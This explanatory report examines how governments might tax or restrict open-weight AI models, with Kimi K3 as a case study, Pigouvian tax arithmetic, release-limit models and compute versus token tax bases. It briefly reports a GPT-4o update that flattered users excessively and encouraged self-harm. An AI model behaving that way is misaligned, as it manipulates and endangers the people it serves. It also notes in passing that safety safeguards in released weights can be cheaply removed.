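# Regulating Open-Weight AI with Taxes and Release Restrictions

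## What open-weight models are and where a rule can reach them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, modify and run it. Most of the best-known AI products, such as ChatGPT and Claude, instead run on computers that the developer or a business partner controls, so the developer can watch for abuse, close an account or withdraw the model. A developer can do none of this to a copy on someone else's machine. Governments that want to limit the harm open-weight models may cause, or to make someone pay for it, can tax them, attach penalties or exemptions to openness, control their release, or restrict their use afterwards. How well these measures work depends on who handles a model between its training and its use, and on which of those people and firms a government can find.

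### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

The models in question are mostly large language models, which take in text and generate more of it. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes such a model as an enormous collection of numbers. During training, an algorithm adjusts these numbers, called weights or parameters, until the system predicts its training text well. The weights hold most of what training produces, and they are the expensive part of the model. Training a leading model takes thousands of high-performance chips running for weeks or months, according to Nagle and Yue (2025) in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. The resulting weights are stored in files, which cost almost nothing to copy.

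A closed model is one whose weights stay on the servers of its developer or a licensed partner. Users reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers.

"Open-source AI" is a looser term. In its strict sense it asks for more than weights: the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that also maintains the standard definition of open-source software, wants the code as well, and enough information about the training data for a skilled outsider to build something equivalent. Few prominent models qualify. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that many releases billed as open leave out the training data or the full code, so that the word overstates how much outsiders can see. (The European Union's AI Act has a legal definition of its own, on which certain exemptions turn.)

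For most regulatory purposes, the weights matter more than a model's other components, because someone who holds them can run the model and adapt it to a new purpose without seeing the training data. Without that data, however, they cannot check where the model came from or what went into it.

### Kimi K3 and the hardware it needs

Kimi K3 is a useful example because it is very capable and very large. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced it on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, and the model soon became the subject of a political dispute in the United States. It is open-weight but not open-source in the strict sense, because the size, collection and labelling of its training data are undisclosed, according to the chipmaker NVIDIA.

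Moonshot AI's documentation, *Kimi K3*, lists the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters and compares its test scores with those of the leading closed models of that month. K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, against 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored ten points below Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. These are the developer's own comparisons, but K3 also tied GPT-5.6 Sol in the general text ranking of Arena, an outside site that ranks models by users' votes, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

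Anyone may download K3, but few people own a machine that can run it. Moonshot stores most of the weights at four bits each, or half a byte, so 2.8 trillion of them take up at least 1.4 terabytes. A good laptop has perhaps 32 gigabytes of memory, about a fortieth of that. K3's design, called a mixture of experts, divides most of the network into 896 blocks and selects 16 of them for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Producing each token uses only about 104 billion weights, less than 4% of the total. This greatly reduces computation but saves very little memory, because the next token may need different blocks and the machine must have them ready.

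Dell offers a compatible server with Nvidia's B300 chips. Eight of these chips cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and hold about 2.3 terabytes, enough for the weights and some working space. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, though Northflank (2026), a cloud company, notes that Moonshot has published no minimum. The larger number is for efficiency. Hyperstack, another cloud company, explains that K3 runs more efficiently when fast links join many chips. This matters to a firm serving thousands of customers, but a single user who can tolerate slow answers needs far fewer chips.

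A well-equipped laptop can run the 31-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4, which takes up about 16 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. Small models also improve quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. If that pace has held, a government can count on models as capable as K3 needing conspicuous hardware for only about a year.

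### From the developer to the private user

The developer of an open-weight model has the most control over it, but loses nearly all of that control when it publishes the weights. Moonshot chose K3's training data, safeguards, licence and release date. It earns money from subscriptions and its own API, and can keep selling both after other firms start offering the same model. Publication also solved a problem for Moonshot, which had stopped taking new subscribers within days of the announcement, when demand exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that open weights "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies have invested in.

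A government can easily spot a developer of this size in its own country, because the developer has staff, premises and large purchases of computing power. Officials can order it to run tests, to wait, or not to publish at all. China's government has this power over Moonshot. The United States has acted on Chinese developers from outside, through export controls on advanced chips that began in 2022. Chan thinks the resulting chip shortage is one reason these developers find open release attractive, so the controls may have encouraged the spread of open-weight models.

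The developer uploads the files to a repository, a website that stores and distributes models. The usual one is Hugging Face, an American company. Downloading public models from it is free, and it earns its money from paid accounts and computing services. It can count downloads, set conditions on them and take a model's page down, and a government with authority over the company can order it to do any of these. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month. But download counts don't show what people did with a model, and taking its page down only prevents later downloads from that site. Moonshot's documentation, for example, also links to ModelScope, a Chinese repository.

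A host runs the model on its own computers and sells access, usually at a price per million tokens. Hosts probably handle most of the use of a model as large as K3. A firm that has the chips can become a host fairly easily because the software is free. SGLang, a widely used hosting program, could run K3 on the day its weights were released (LMSYS, *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3*, 2026). The number of providers on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hosts and developers, rose from 78 to 131 in a year (OpenRouter, *State of AI 2026*, 2026).

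To a regulator, a host looks much like the developer of a closed model. The host receives every request, so it can keep records, screen for misuse, check who its customers are and refuse to serve them. It also has revenue, invoices and an address. A government can require these safeguards and inspect the host's records and finances if the host is on its territory or sells to its residents, although enforcement against a foreign host is harder.

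Moonshot collects its own money at the same point. The K3 licence lets anyone use, modify and sell copies of the model without paying Moonshot. But a company that sells access to the model must first make a separate agreement with Moonshot AI if its group has revenue above $20 million in any twelve months. A business that uses K3 only internally owes nothing, whatever its size. Moonshot does not explain this exemption, but it would find internal use hard to count.

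Some users fine-tune the model before using it, which means they train it further to change its behaviour, at a small fraction of the original cost. These users range from start-ups building a legal assistant to university laboratories and hobbyists. They decide how the new version behaves. They earn money only from their own product, and often earn none. If they publish the new version, someone else may modify it again. Casper and colleagues observe that a model can pass through many hands in several countries this way, until it is hard to say who should answer for a harm. A government can find the versions that people publish or sell. If someone fine-tunes a model privately on rented chips, the company that rents out the chips may be able to see this, but mainly as computing time.

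Businesses can buy access to an open model from a host or run it themselves (self-hosting). Open models are already common among businesses. In a survey by the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers who were adding AI to their applications used open models, though fewer were running one in production. A business earns from the product it builds or from the labour it saves. Because it is a registered taxpayer that keeps accounts, a government can audit it, ask which models it uses, or bar certain models from public contracts. But self-hosting removes the transaction that a tax or reporting rule would most naturally apply to, since the accounts list spending on a server and electricity but no purchase of tokens.

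A private user running a small model on a laptop leaves even less of a trace, because there is no account, invoice or intermediary once the download has finished. Nagle and Yue call complete measurement of open-model use "nearly impossible" for this reason. A government can forbid such use, but it would usually learn of a breach only by accident or while investigating another offence.

### What a developer gives up on publication

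Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model once people have downloaded them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues note that if the fault had been in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, OpenAI could have published a better model but could not have withdrawn the old one.

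No one can monitor how an open-weight model is used on private hardware. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the developer of a closed model can still detect misuse after release, ban users, and improve the safeguards when someone finds a weakness. Hosts of an open-weight model can do some of this for their own customers, but a customer who objects can switch hosts or run the model themselves.

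The safeguards inside the model are also weak protection, because anyone who holds the weights can remove them cheaply. Users may even weaken them by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training and standard tests often missed the change. Licence terms are weak protection too. Meta's Llama licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used the models anyway.

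These facts make a mistaken approval harder to correct than a mistaken delay. A government that delays a harmless model can allow its release later, although people lose the model's benefits in the meantime. A government has no equivalent remedy after it allows the release of a dangerous model. Not every open-weight release is dangerous, however. If a model can do little harm, permanent copies of it are not a problem, and they are an advantage for its users.

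### What users gain

Price is the easiest benefit to measure. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on cybersecurity tasks that both models solved every time. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from Anthropic, cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.12. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro cost $0.28. The saving is much less certain against a cheap closed model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared DeepSeek V4 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on seven tests and found DeepSeek V4 cheaper on five. Its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more.

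Competition explains much of the difference. The developer of a closed model can charge for the model as well as for the computing. Hosts of an open-weight model compete to sell the same thing, so the price tends towards the cost of running it. Nagle and Yue estimated that users worldwide could have saved about $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching wherever an open model was both cheaper and better on standard tests. This estimate is on the high side because it considers only price and test scores. As Nagle and Yue acknowledge, trust in a supplier, the trouble of switching and unease about foreign models also matter to users.

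Self-hosting also improves privacy. A hospital that runs a model itself can process patient records without sending them to an outside company, as it would have to if it bought access from a host. But James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, warned in Scientific American that users may not know what is in a model whose history is undisclosed, or whether it might send their data elsewhere.

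A supplier cannot change or retire a model that the user already holds, which is valuable to a business that has built a product around it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires the weights, and the release of DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025 let independent researchers examine a model close to the best then available. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists cost, auditability, privacy and control over one's own systems as reasons for adoption. The Initiative advocates openness, but its list matches AISI's fairly closely.

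The privacy and independence that open-weight models offer are hard to separate from their risks. A hospital can keep its records private because nobody monitors its copy of the model, and it can rely on that copy next year because nobody can recall it. A rule that restored monitoring or recall for everyone would also remove these benefits, which is one reason to ask which models need such a rule.

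### How far open models trail, and how much people use them

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months. They take a strong open model, find the closed model that performed about as well, and count the time between the two releases. Estimates from 2026 range from four to eight months.

| Estimate by | Date | What the tests covered | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
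| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 in five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Spatial reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. This is likely because public questions end up in training data or because developers tune their models towards them. Two of CAISI's nine tests had undisclosed questions, and its estimate is the longest in the table. The choice of model also matters. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be similar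 overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which is a lag of about six months.

It is not clear whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months in cybersecurity through most of 2025, so its July figure was an improvement for open models. But it warned that the result could not be used to predict whether open models would match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. Epoch AI's October estimate is near the top of AISI's range, but the two organizations used different tests.

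Overall scores can also hide a larger gap in a particular skill. K3 came close to the best closed models on many of Moonshot's benchmarks, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below them at hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. In a test with 41 known software flaws, K3 never gained the ability to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest models did so 20 times on average. K3 was still better than GLM-5.2, and it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts on the simulated network, which had no active defenders.

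Use of open models has grown much faster than spending on them. On OpenRouter, open-weight models handled 31% of tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending, which implies that their tokens cost, on average, roughly eight to ten times as much as tokens from open models. The web company Vercel, whose gateway also connects software to many models, saw a similar rise. Open-weight models handled 11% of its tokens in April 2026 and 36% in July, when they received nearly 9% of its customers' spending. Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that their share of tokens reached 56% in August.

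Neither service covers the whole market. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handled just under 1% of it in 2025, and its customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch between models. The figures leave out subscriptions to chatbots such as ChatGPT, which would raise the closed share. A broader estimate in July 2026 from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and supports open models, put the open share lower, at about a third of use and 4% of revenue. Counting self-hosted use would raise the open share, but nobody has measured by how much.

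## How large a corrective tax on an open-weight model should be

A corrective tax charges people for the harm their activity does to others. The economist Arthur Pigou set out the idea in 1920, with factory smoke as one of his examples. Suppose a mill's smoke does $3 of damage to the neighbours for every metre of cloth the mill makes. The owner doesn't pay for this damage, so will make a metre of cloth that earns only $1 more than it costs to produce. Taken together, the owner and the neighbours are $2 worse off. A tax of $3 a metre makes that metre unprofitable. The owner will still make cloth that earns $5 more than it costs to produce, and should, because that gain is larger than the damage from the smoke.

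Economists call the damage an external harm, because it falls on people outside the sale. An activity can also have external benefits, as when one firm's discoveries teach its rivals something for free. The efficient tax allows for both:

*Corrective tax = marginal external harm − marginal external benefit*

"Marginal" means the harm or benefit from one more unit of the activity, such as one more metre of cloth. If the benefit is larger than the harm, the corrective tax is negative, so the government should pay a subsidy instead.

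### What changes when the weights are free

It is easy to set a corrective tax for the mill because it sells every metre of cloth, and every metre does about the same damage. Setting one for an open-weight model is harder because the developer gives away the weights, and the damage depends almost entirely on who uses them.

Some proposed corrective taxes on AI depend on the developer's income. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) suggested a tax of *T = R × M*, where *R* is a system's revenue and *M* is a score for how badly the system serves what humanity wants. The tax would take all the revenue of a system with the worst score, 1. Avi-Yonah (2025), in *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, proposed an income tax on each AI program, with a rate that rises with measured harms such as the number of false statements it produces. Both taxes would raise no money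 from a model that earns nothing, however much harm it does. A developer such as Moonshot AI earns money from its own paid service, but those earnings are a poor guide to what people do with the free copies.

The harm from an open-weight model also depends on which models people already have. A reader's comment on *Data Taxation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts AI with car exhaust. A thousand motorists do about a thousand times as much harm as one, but the first company to reach a new level of AI capability adds more risk than those that reach it later. By the same reasoning, the tenth open-weight model of a given ability should be taxed much less than the first. Its external benefits are probably smaller too.

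### A worked example

Suppose a developer publishes a model and a million people use it for a year, until a better one replaces it. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Each person processes 10 million tokens. A hundred of them use the model for fraud, and each costs victims $200,000, for a total of $20 million. The other users do no harm. Together they gain $30 million from the model after paying for computing, and their work brings another $5 million of benefits to third parties, for instance through research they publish.

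The government could tax each unit of use. Losses from fraud average $2 per million tokens and benefits to third parties average 50 cents, so the formula gives a tax of $1.50 per million tokens, or $15 per user. If everyone keeps using the model, the tax raises $15 million, of which the fraudsters pay $1,500. None of them has much reason to stop, because $15 is trivial compared with the proceeds of a $200,000 fraud. The tax instead deters harmless users who gain less than $15 from the model. If 100,000 users who each gain $10 stop using it, they lose $1 million in total and third parties lose $500,000 of benefits.

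The $1.50 rate is an average that is wrong for every user. The right rate is a tax of about $20,000 per million tokens for fraudsters and a subsidy of 50 cents for everyone else. But a government that knew which users were fraudsters could prosecute them instead. If it must set one rate for everyone and fraudsters ignore it, the best rate is the 50-cent subsidy, because only harmless users will respond. A tax on use would work better against spam, because spammers process many tokens for a tiny return on each message.

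The government could instead charge the developer once, when it publishes the weights. The charge would be $15 million, which is the $20 million of fraud minus the $5 million of benefits to third parties. The developer will compare this with what publication is worth to it in reputation, outside improvements to the model and customers for its paid services. If publication is worth $50 million, the developer pays and publishes, and the fraud goes ahead as before because the charge doesn't raise the cost of using the model. If publication is worth only $8 million, the developer keeps the weights private, which eliminates all the fraud and all the benefits.

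The $15 million charge is also too high, because it leaves out the $30 million that harmless users gain. A tax on use can ignore that gain, since users already consider it when they decide whether to use the model. But the developer receives none of it, so it is an external benefit of the decision to publish. Including it brings the external benefits to $35 million, against $20 million of harm, and the formula then gives a *subsidy* of $15 million. If the charge deterred the developer for whom publication was worth $8 million, society would lose $23 million overall.

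This is the best economic argument for treating open models more gently than closed ones. The developer of a closed model collects part of its users' gain through the price, so less of the benefit is external. But the argument has two weaknesses. The developer of a closed model can catch some of the fraudsters, so its model may do less harm, and the $30 million is a real gain only if the users had nothing nearly as good before.

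### Which harms a government can price

The invented example assumes that the amount of fraud is known, but a real government would have to estimate it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) assesses how well a tax would fit each of the main harms of AI. It argues that a corrective tax should fall on something that officials can measure, that closely tracks the harm, and that the taxpayer can reduce.

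The electricity and water that data centres use fit these conditions best. Utilities already meter both, the strain on local supplies grows with use, and a company can use less by making its models more efficient. But a litre of water matters more in a dry region than in a wet one, and officials would struggle to separate what AI uses from what a data centre's other work uses. At the other extreme, Faivre and Cen doubt that governments should tax privacy violations or discrimination at all, because taxing them suggests that a company may commit them as long as it pays.

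Cyberattacks are a textbook externality because the victims bear the direct losses, the legal costs, and the cost of insurance and better security, while the developer and its users bear little of this. The right tax is hard to choose because a government would have to set it when the developer releases the model, before anyone knows which of the model's abilities criminals will exploit or who those criminals will be.

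Catastrophic harms are even harder to price, because nobody has a good estimate of how likely they are. Suppose the model in the example might also contribute to an attack that does $1 trillion of damage. If the chance is one in a million, the expected harm is $1 million, and the subsidy falls only from $15 million to $14 million. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the expected harm is $100 million, and the subsidy becomes a charge of $85 million. Faivre and Cen call such estimates "inherently speculative", and it is unclear what evidence a tax office could use to choose between the two probabilities.

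They do give a rule for where to apply the tax. A tax close to the user makes sense when harm grows with use and people can easily cut back. When harm is irreversible, the tax should fall close to the source, and their example is the unrestricted availability of frontier models without safeguards. For an open-weight model, this rule suggests taxing publication.

Yet to address the risks of large models, they suggest a tax on unusually high profits. As they acknowledge, this wouldn't put a price on any particular harm or distinguish good uses of a model from bad ones. It would also collect very little from a developer that gives its best model away, and they mention elsewhere that a tax aimed at profit-driven harms might exempt open-weight models. Their case for the tax is stronger when its purpose is to raise money, because a government doesn't need to know the exact cost of cyberattacks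 to pay for model testing. In the 2026 fiscal year, the US Congress provided at most $10 million for CAISI.

### When the developer and the regulator disagree about the risk

A tax can fail even if the regulator has a good estimate of the harm, because the developer may not believe that estimate. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) presents an economic model of this problem, in which a single developer sells an AI system to *N* identical households over two periods. Each additional user harms every household by an unknown amount. In the first period, the developer can sell to everyone or run a beta test with a limited number of users. A larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is. In the second period, the developer can sell to everyone or withdraw the system.

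Without a test, society should allow the release if

*u − i ≥ (N + χ)e*

Here *u* is what a user gains from the system, *i* is the harm the user expects to suffer personally, and *e* is the expected harm one more user does to each household. The symbol *χ* is 1 if the developer suffers as much as a household and 0 if it doesn't suffer at all. An unregulated developer counts only its own share of the harm, so it releases whenever *u − i ≥ χe*. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are at least as optimistic as the rest of society, so a developer's estimate of *e* tends to be too low.

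"Regulating Open-Weight AI with Taxes and Release Restrictions" considers two kinds of corrective tax. One makes the developer pay for harm after it happens. This works perfectly if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, but an optimistic developer expects a small bill and releases too much. In the fraud example, a developer that expected 10 fraudsters would plan for $2 million of damages and then owe $20 million.

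The other kind of tax charges for expected harm in advance. To get the right result, the regulator must charge optimistic developers more, because pessimistic ones already hold back for fear of the harm they would suffer themselves. Every developer then has a reason to pretend to be pessimistic. If the regulator can't tell who is pretending, it has to charge everyone one rate, based on the average developer, and that rate generally produces the wrong amount of testing.

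The best policy in their model is a rule on quantity. If the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator first allows only a test release of limited size, then approves the system or orders its withdrawal depending on the results. The regulator doesn't need to know what developers believe, because even the most pessimistic of them wants to sell up to the limit. A tax can achieve the same result only if it changes abruptly at the limit, for example by taking all the revenue of any developer that exceeds it, which is effectively a ban on exceeding the limit.

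The result depends heavily on whose estimate of the risk is used to measure welfare. Guerreiro and colleagues use the regulator's, so in their model the regulator is never too cautious. If developers are right and the regulator is wrong, the same policy blocks useful systems. Guerreiro and colleagues also note that the economist Joshua Gans reached the opposite conclusion about taxes in 2025, using a model in which charges set in advance do produce the best outcome. His model leaves out the private disagreement about risk that their result depends on.

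Open weights strain their model in three ways:

- **Withdrawal.** The second stage depends on the regulator's power to withdraw the system. When a release is irreversible, testing by release loses its value and the policy shrinks to a single decision: allow the release if the expected benefit is at least as large as the expected harm, and otherwise forbid it. A developer could get around this by offering the model as a hosted service first and publishing the weights later, although such a test would show little about what people do once they have removed the safeguards.
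- **Revenue.** When Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a tax can't exceed the developer's sales, charging for harm after it happens fails even if everyone agrees about the risk. The sales revenue from free weights is zero.
- **Users' gains.** The developer in their model charges the highest price that users will pay, so it captures their entire gain. The developer of a free model captures almost none of it, and may therefore publish too little as well as too much.

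### Whether to tax openness or subsidise it

Many economists think the external benefits of openness are large. Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI* has 30 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Claudia Goldin, and urges governments to promote open-source AI rather than restrict it. The signatories expect open-source AI to help start-ups enter the market, increase competition and let more people check models for faults. They accept that there is "vigorous debate" about misuse, but don't estimate either side of the formula. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) makes a similar case, though Microsoft sells the cloud computing on which many open models run. The letter argues from the history of open-source software, which it credits with giving American engineers a shared foundation of knowledge.

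The best available number comes from Nagle and Yue, who estimated that users could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching to open models. Only part of this would be a gain to society, because closed developers would lose much of what users saved.

Albrecht (2026) shows in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that the sign of a corrective tax can easily flip. He argues that the right tax on computing power could be negative, because computing power plausibly has external benefits: producers learn from one another, and cheap computing leads to unplanned inventions. But he does not recommend a subsidy, because he distrusts arguments of this kind in general. Anyone can justify a policy by asserting that AI is wonderful or that it is going to kill us, and this warning applies equally to policies on open-weight models.

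A subsidy could also backfire. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) modelled a developer that chooses its licence fee and how open to be, and a customer that builds a product on the developer's model. In some conditions the developer keeps its fee low so that the customer gains experience with the model and is reluctant to switch to a rival later. A subsidy for using the model can lead the developer to abandon this strategy, raise its fee by more than the subsidy and become less open, which leaves the customer worse off. In other conditions a small subsidy helps everyone in the market, so the result is a reason to design subsidies carefully. The result also applies less to a model that anyone can use without paying a fee.

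In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) argues against special treatment for openness. He says open-source generative AI often makes unlawful conduct easier and harms the environment without weakening the dominant companies much. He also says its supporters use words like "democratization" to win exemptions they haven't earned. If he is right about competition, one of the main external benefits of openness is much smaller than the economists' statement suggests.

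At least one public proposal would tax closed models and spare open ones. In May 2026 the investor Mark Cuban suggested a US federal tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens on commercial AI providers, according to Digital Today. To limit the burden on innovation, it would exempt open-source models and anything people run on their own devices. Cuban expected the tax to raise about $10 billion a year at first and to push companies to use less electricity. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has suggested a similar tax for technology in general. It would rise with the restrictions a company places on its technology and fall to zero if the company open-sources it, according to CryptoNewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*.

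Cuban's concern about electricity doesn't justify exempting open models, because an open model in a data centre uses electricity too. The exemption needs the separate argument about external benefits. It also has a practical justification, since tokens from open models are much cheaper and a flat charge per token would raise their price by a far larger percentage. But the proposal, as reported, leaves unclear whether a company that sells access to an open model counts as a commercial provider, and such companies probably handle most of the use of the largest open models.

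Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, replied that the tax would fall only on American companies and make foreign models more attractive. He also expected the government to build a system for tracking everyone's use of AI. Another objection concerns tax neutrality, roughly the idea that taxes shouldn't favour one way of doing something over another. Neutrality was a common theme among the specialists whose views Leddy collected in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. An exemption for open models departs from it unless their external benefits really are larger.

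No government is known to have proposed a tax specifically on open-weight models. Politicians' proposals for AI taxes mostly concern jobs, electricity and the distribution of profits. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the main American ones. A House bill from Greg Casar and two other Democrats would tax major AI companies on the value of their tokens or on their AI revenue, whichever yields more, at rates that start at 2% and 3% and rise with unemployment. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants a tax based partly on the energy that data centres use, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give the public shares in them. Proposals in other countries are also mainly about lost jobs, and most are vague about what they would tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining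 How Is Elusive* (2026). In an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, Casar describes both of his bill's measures as ways to count how much AI companies are selling. By that description, a developer would owe nothing for publishing weights for free, but a large company that sold access to the same model might owe tax.

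## What a tax could be charged on, and what would escape it

A government that wants to tax AI needs something it can measure. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists options in the United States, from a fee on data centres' water use to a surcharge on companies that lay off workers. None of the 34 is a tax on publishing weights. Many apply only where there is a sale or a large data centre, so a person who runs an open model on a laptop would not pay them.

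Six tax bases could apply to open-weight models:

| Tax base | Who pays | What officials count | Who reports it | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Developer | Arithmetic operations, or model size and data | Developer or its cloud company | Models trained abroad |
| Tokens sold | Seller of access | Tokens or their price | Seller or its cloud company | Self-hosted models |
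| Data-centre revenue | Data-centre operator | Receipts | Operator | Foreign data centres, small in-house servers |
| Electricity or chips | Data centre, or buyer of the chips | Kilowatt-hours, or chips sold | Utility or chip seller | Laptops, chips already in use |
| Imported AI services | Foreign seller or its customer | Payments across the border | Seller or customer | Free downloads |
| Publication | Developer | Releases or downloads | Developer or repository | Foreign and anonymous releases |

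### Training computation

A developer would owe a tax on training before anyone could copy the weights, whether it later sold the model or gave it away. Officials could check the amount owed fairly easily for a large model, because few organisations train on that scale and cloud companies already record the computing they sell. The European Union's AI Act uses training computation to help decide which models are subject to extra rules.

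One formula, drafted at a policy hackathon with the aim of slowing progress towards general-purpose AI as capable as people, uses a model's size and its training data as a proxy:

*Tax = F(P, D₁) − F(P, D₀)*, where *F(P, D) = max(γPD − c, 0)*

Here *P* is the number of parameters, *D₀* and *D₁* are the bytes of data the model has been trained on by the start and end of this round of training, *γ* is the tax rate, and *c* is an allowance that exempts small models. The proposal's example sets *γ* so that a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text would owe $1 billion. At that rate, a skin-cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images would owe 73 cents, even without the allowance.

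The formula works badly for people who build on open models. It counts earlier training so that a developer can't split one long run into several short ones, each below the allowance. But once a model is above the allowance, *c* cancels out of the subtraction, and anyone who trains the model further pays for every extra byte. At the example's rate, a start-up that fine-tuned the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 on 10 megabytes of legal documents would owe about $3,600, and one that used a gigabyte would owe about $356,000. The formula also counts all of K3's weights, though K3 uses only a few of them for each token, so the tax on K3 would be about 27 times the tax on a conventional model that took the same computation to train. Officials would need Moonshot's cooperation to calculate its own bill, because Moonshot hasn't disclosed the size of K3's training data.

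A larger problem is that developers can move training abroad. Albrecht expects a tax in the United States alone to push training to Canada, the Gulf states or wherever else electricity is cheap and taxes are lower. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, makes the same objection and notes that AI firms are already looking at Brazil and Mexico for data centres. The government can still tax domestic sales of a closed model trained abroad, but people at home can use an open model trained abroad without anyone having paid the tax.

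A broader compute tax would cover running models as well as training them, so the law would have to define computing. Albrecht asks whether it would include a chip that renders a video game, or a phone that corrects its owner's spelling. He argues that companies would relabel their computing to avoid a narrow definition, while a broad one would tax everything with a processor. A bill from Senator Mark Kelly shows how hard the drafting is. According to the tax columnist Leahey (2026), it puts a price on "computational processing" and defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of data. Because this measures the amount of data rather than the work a computer does with it, a tiny model and K3 could process the same document and count the same number of units, though K3 would do thousands of times as much arithmetic.

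### Why economists prefer to tax consumption

Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, give the main economic argument for taxing tokens rather than computing. Computing hardware is capital, which companies buy to produce something else. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that a government raising revenue should generally tax final consumption rather than inputs. Suppose a drug company can screen molecules with AI for $1 million or in a laboratory for $1.1 million. A 20% compute tax would make the laboratory cheaper for the company. If the company switched, $100,000 of resources would be wasted and the government would collect nothing. A tax on the finished drug would raise money without changing how the company screens molecules.

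A token tax on a household's use of a chatbot is a tax on consumption, and a government could collect it through an existing sales tax or value-added tax (VAT). Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommend token taxes, with exemptions for business use, for an economy in which AI does much of the work but people still consume most of what it produces. They see compute taxes as mainly suited to an economy further in the future, in which AI systems use a growing share of output for their own purposes and a tax on human consumption would miss that share.

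Albrecht agrees with them about compute and repeats their comparison with "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". He adds that spending on computing is small relative to the American economy, so a tax would need a very high rate to pay for anything like a basic income. Doubling a tax's rate roughly quadruples the economic loss it causes.

ITIF opposes token taxes too. In *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation*, ITIF argues that a firm would pay more the more it used AI to improve its work, and that small firms would find the cost hardest to absorb. Korinek and Lockwood's business exemption would meet most of this objection. ITIF also doubts that governments need the money. By its calculation, labour's share of national income would have to drop from 57% to 52% in a single year before tax revenue fell below the previous year's level. But a government could struggle to pay its bills even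 if revenue held steady, because spending on people who had lost their jobs would rise at the same time.

These arguments are about taxes meant to raise revenue. Korinek and Lockwood explicitly leave aside taxes meant to correct harms. If training a certain kind of model puts other people at risk, a tax on training might be justified even though a general tax on computing would be wasteful.

### How a token tax would work

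Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) give the most detailed plan for a token tax in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. They want the tax to replace the revenue governments would lose if AI took over paid work, and present it as a subject for research rather than a finished policy.

An AI company pays a percentage of what it bills for tokens, for example 10%, as tax. The money goes to the country where the customer is billed, wherever the model runs, so countries without AI companies or data centres also receive some. Companies below a revenue threshold owe nothing.

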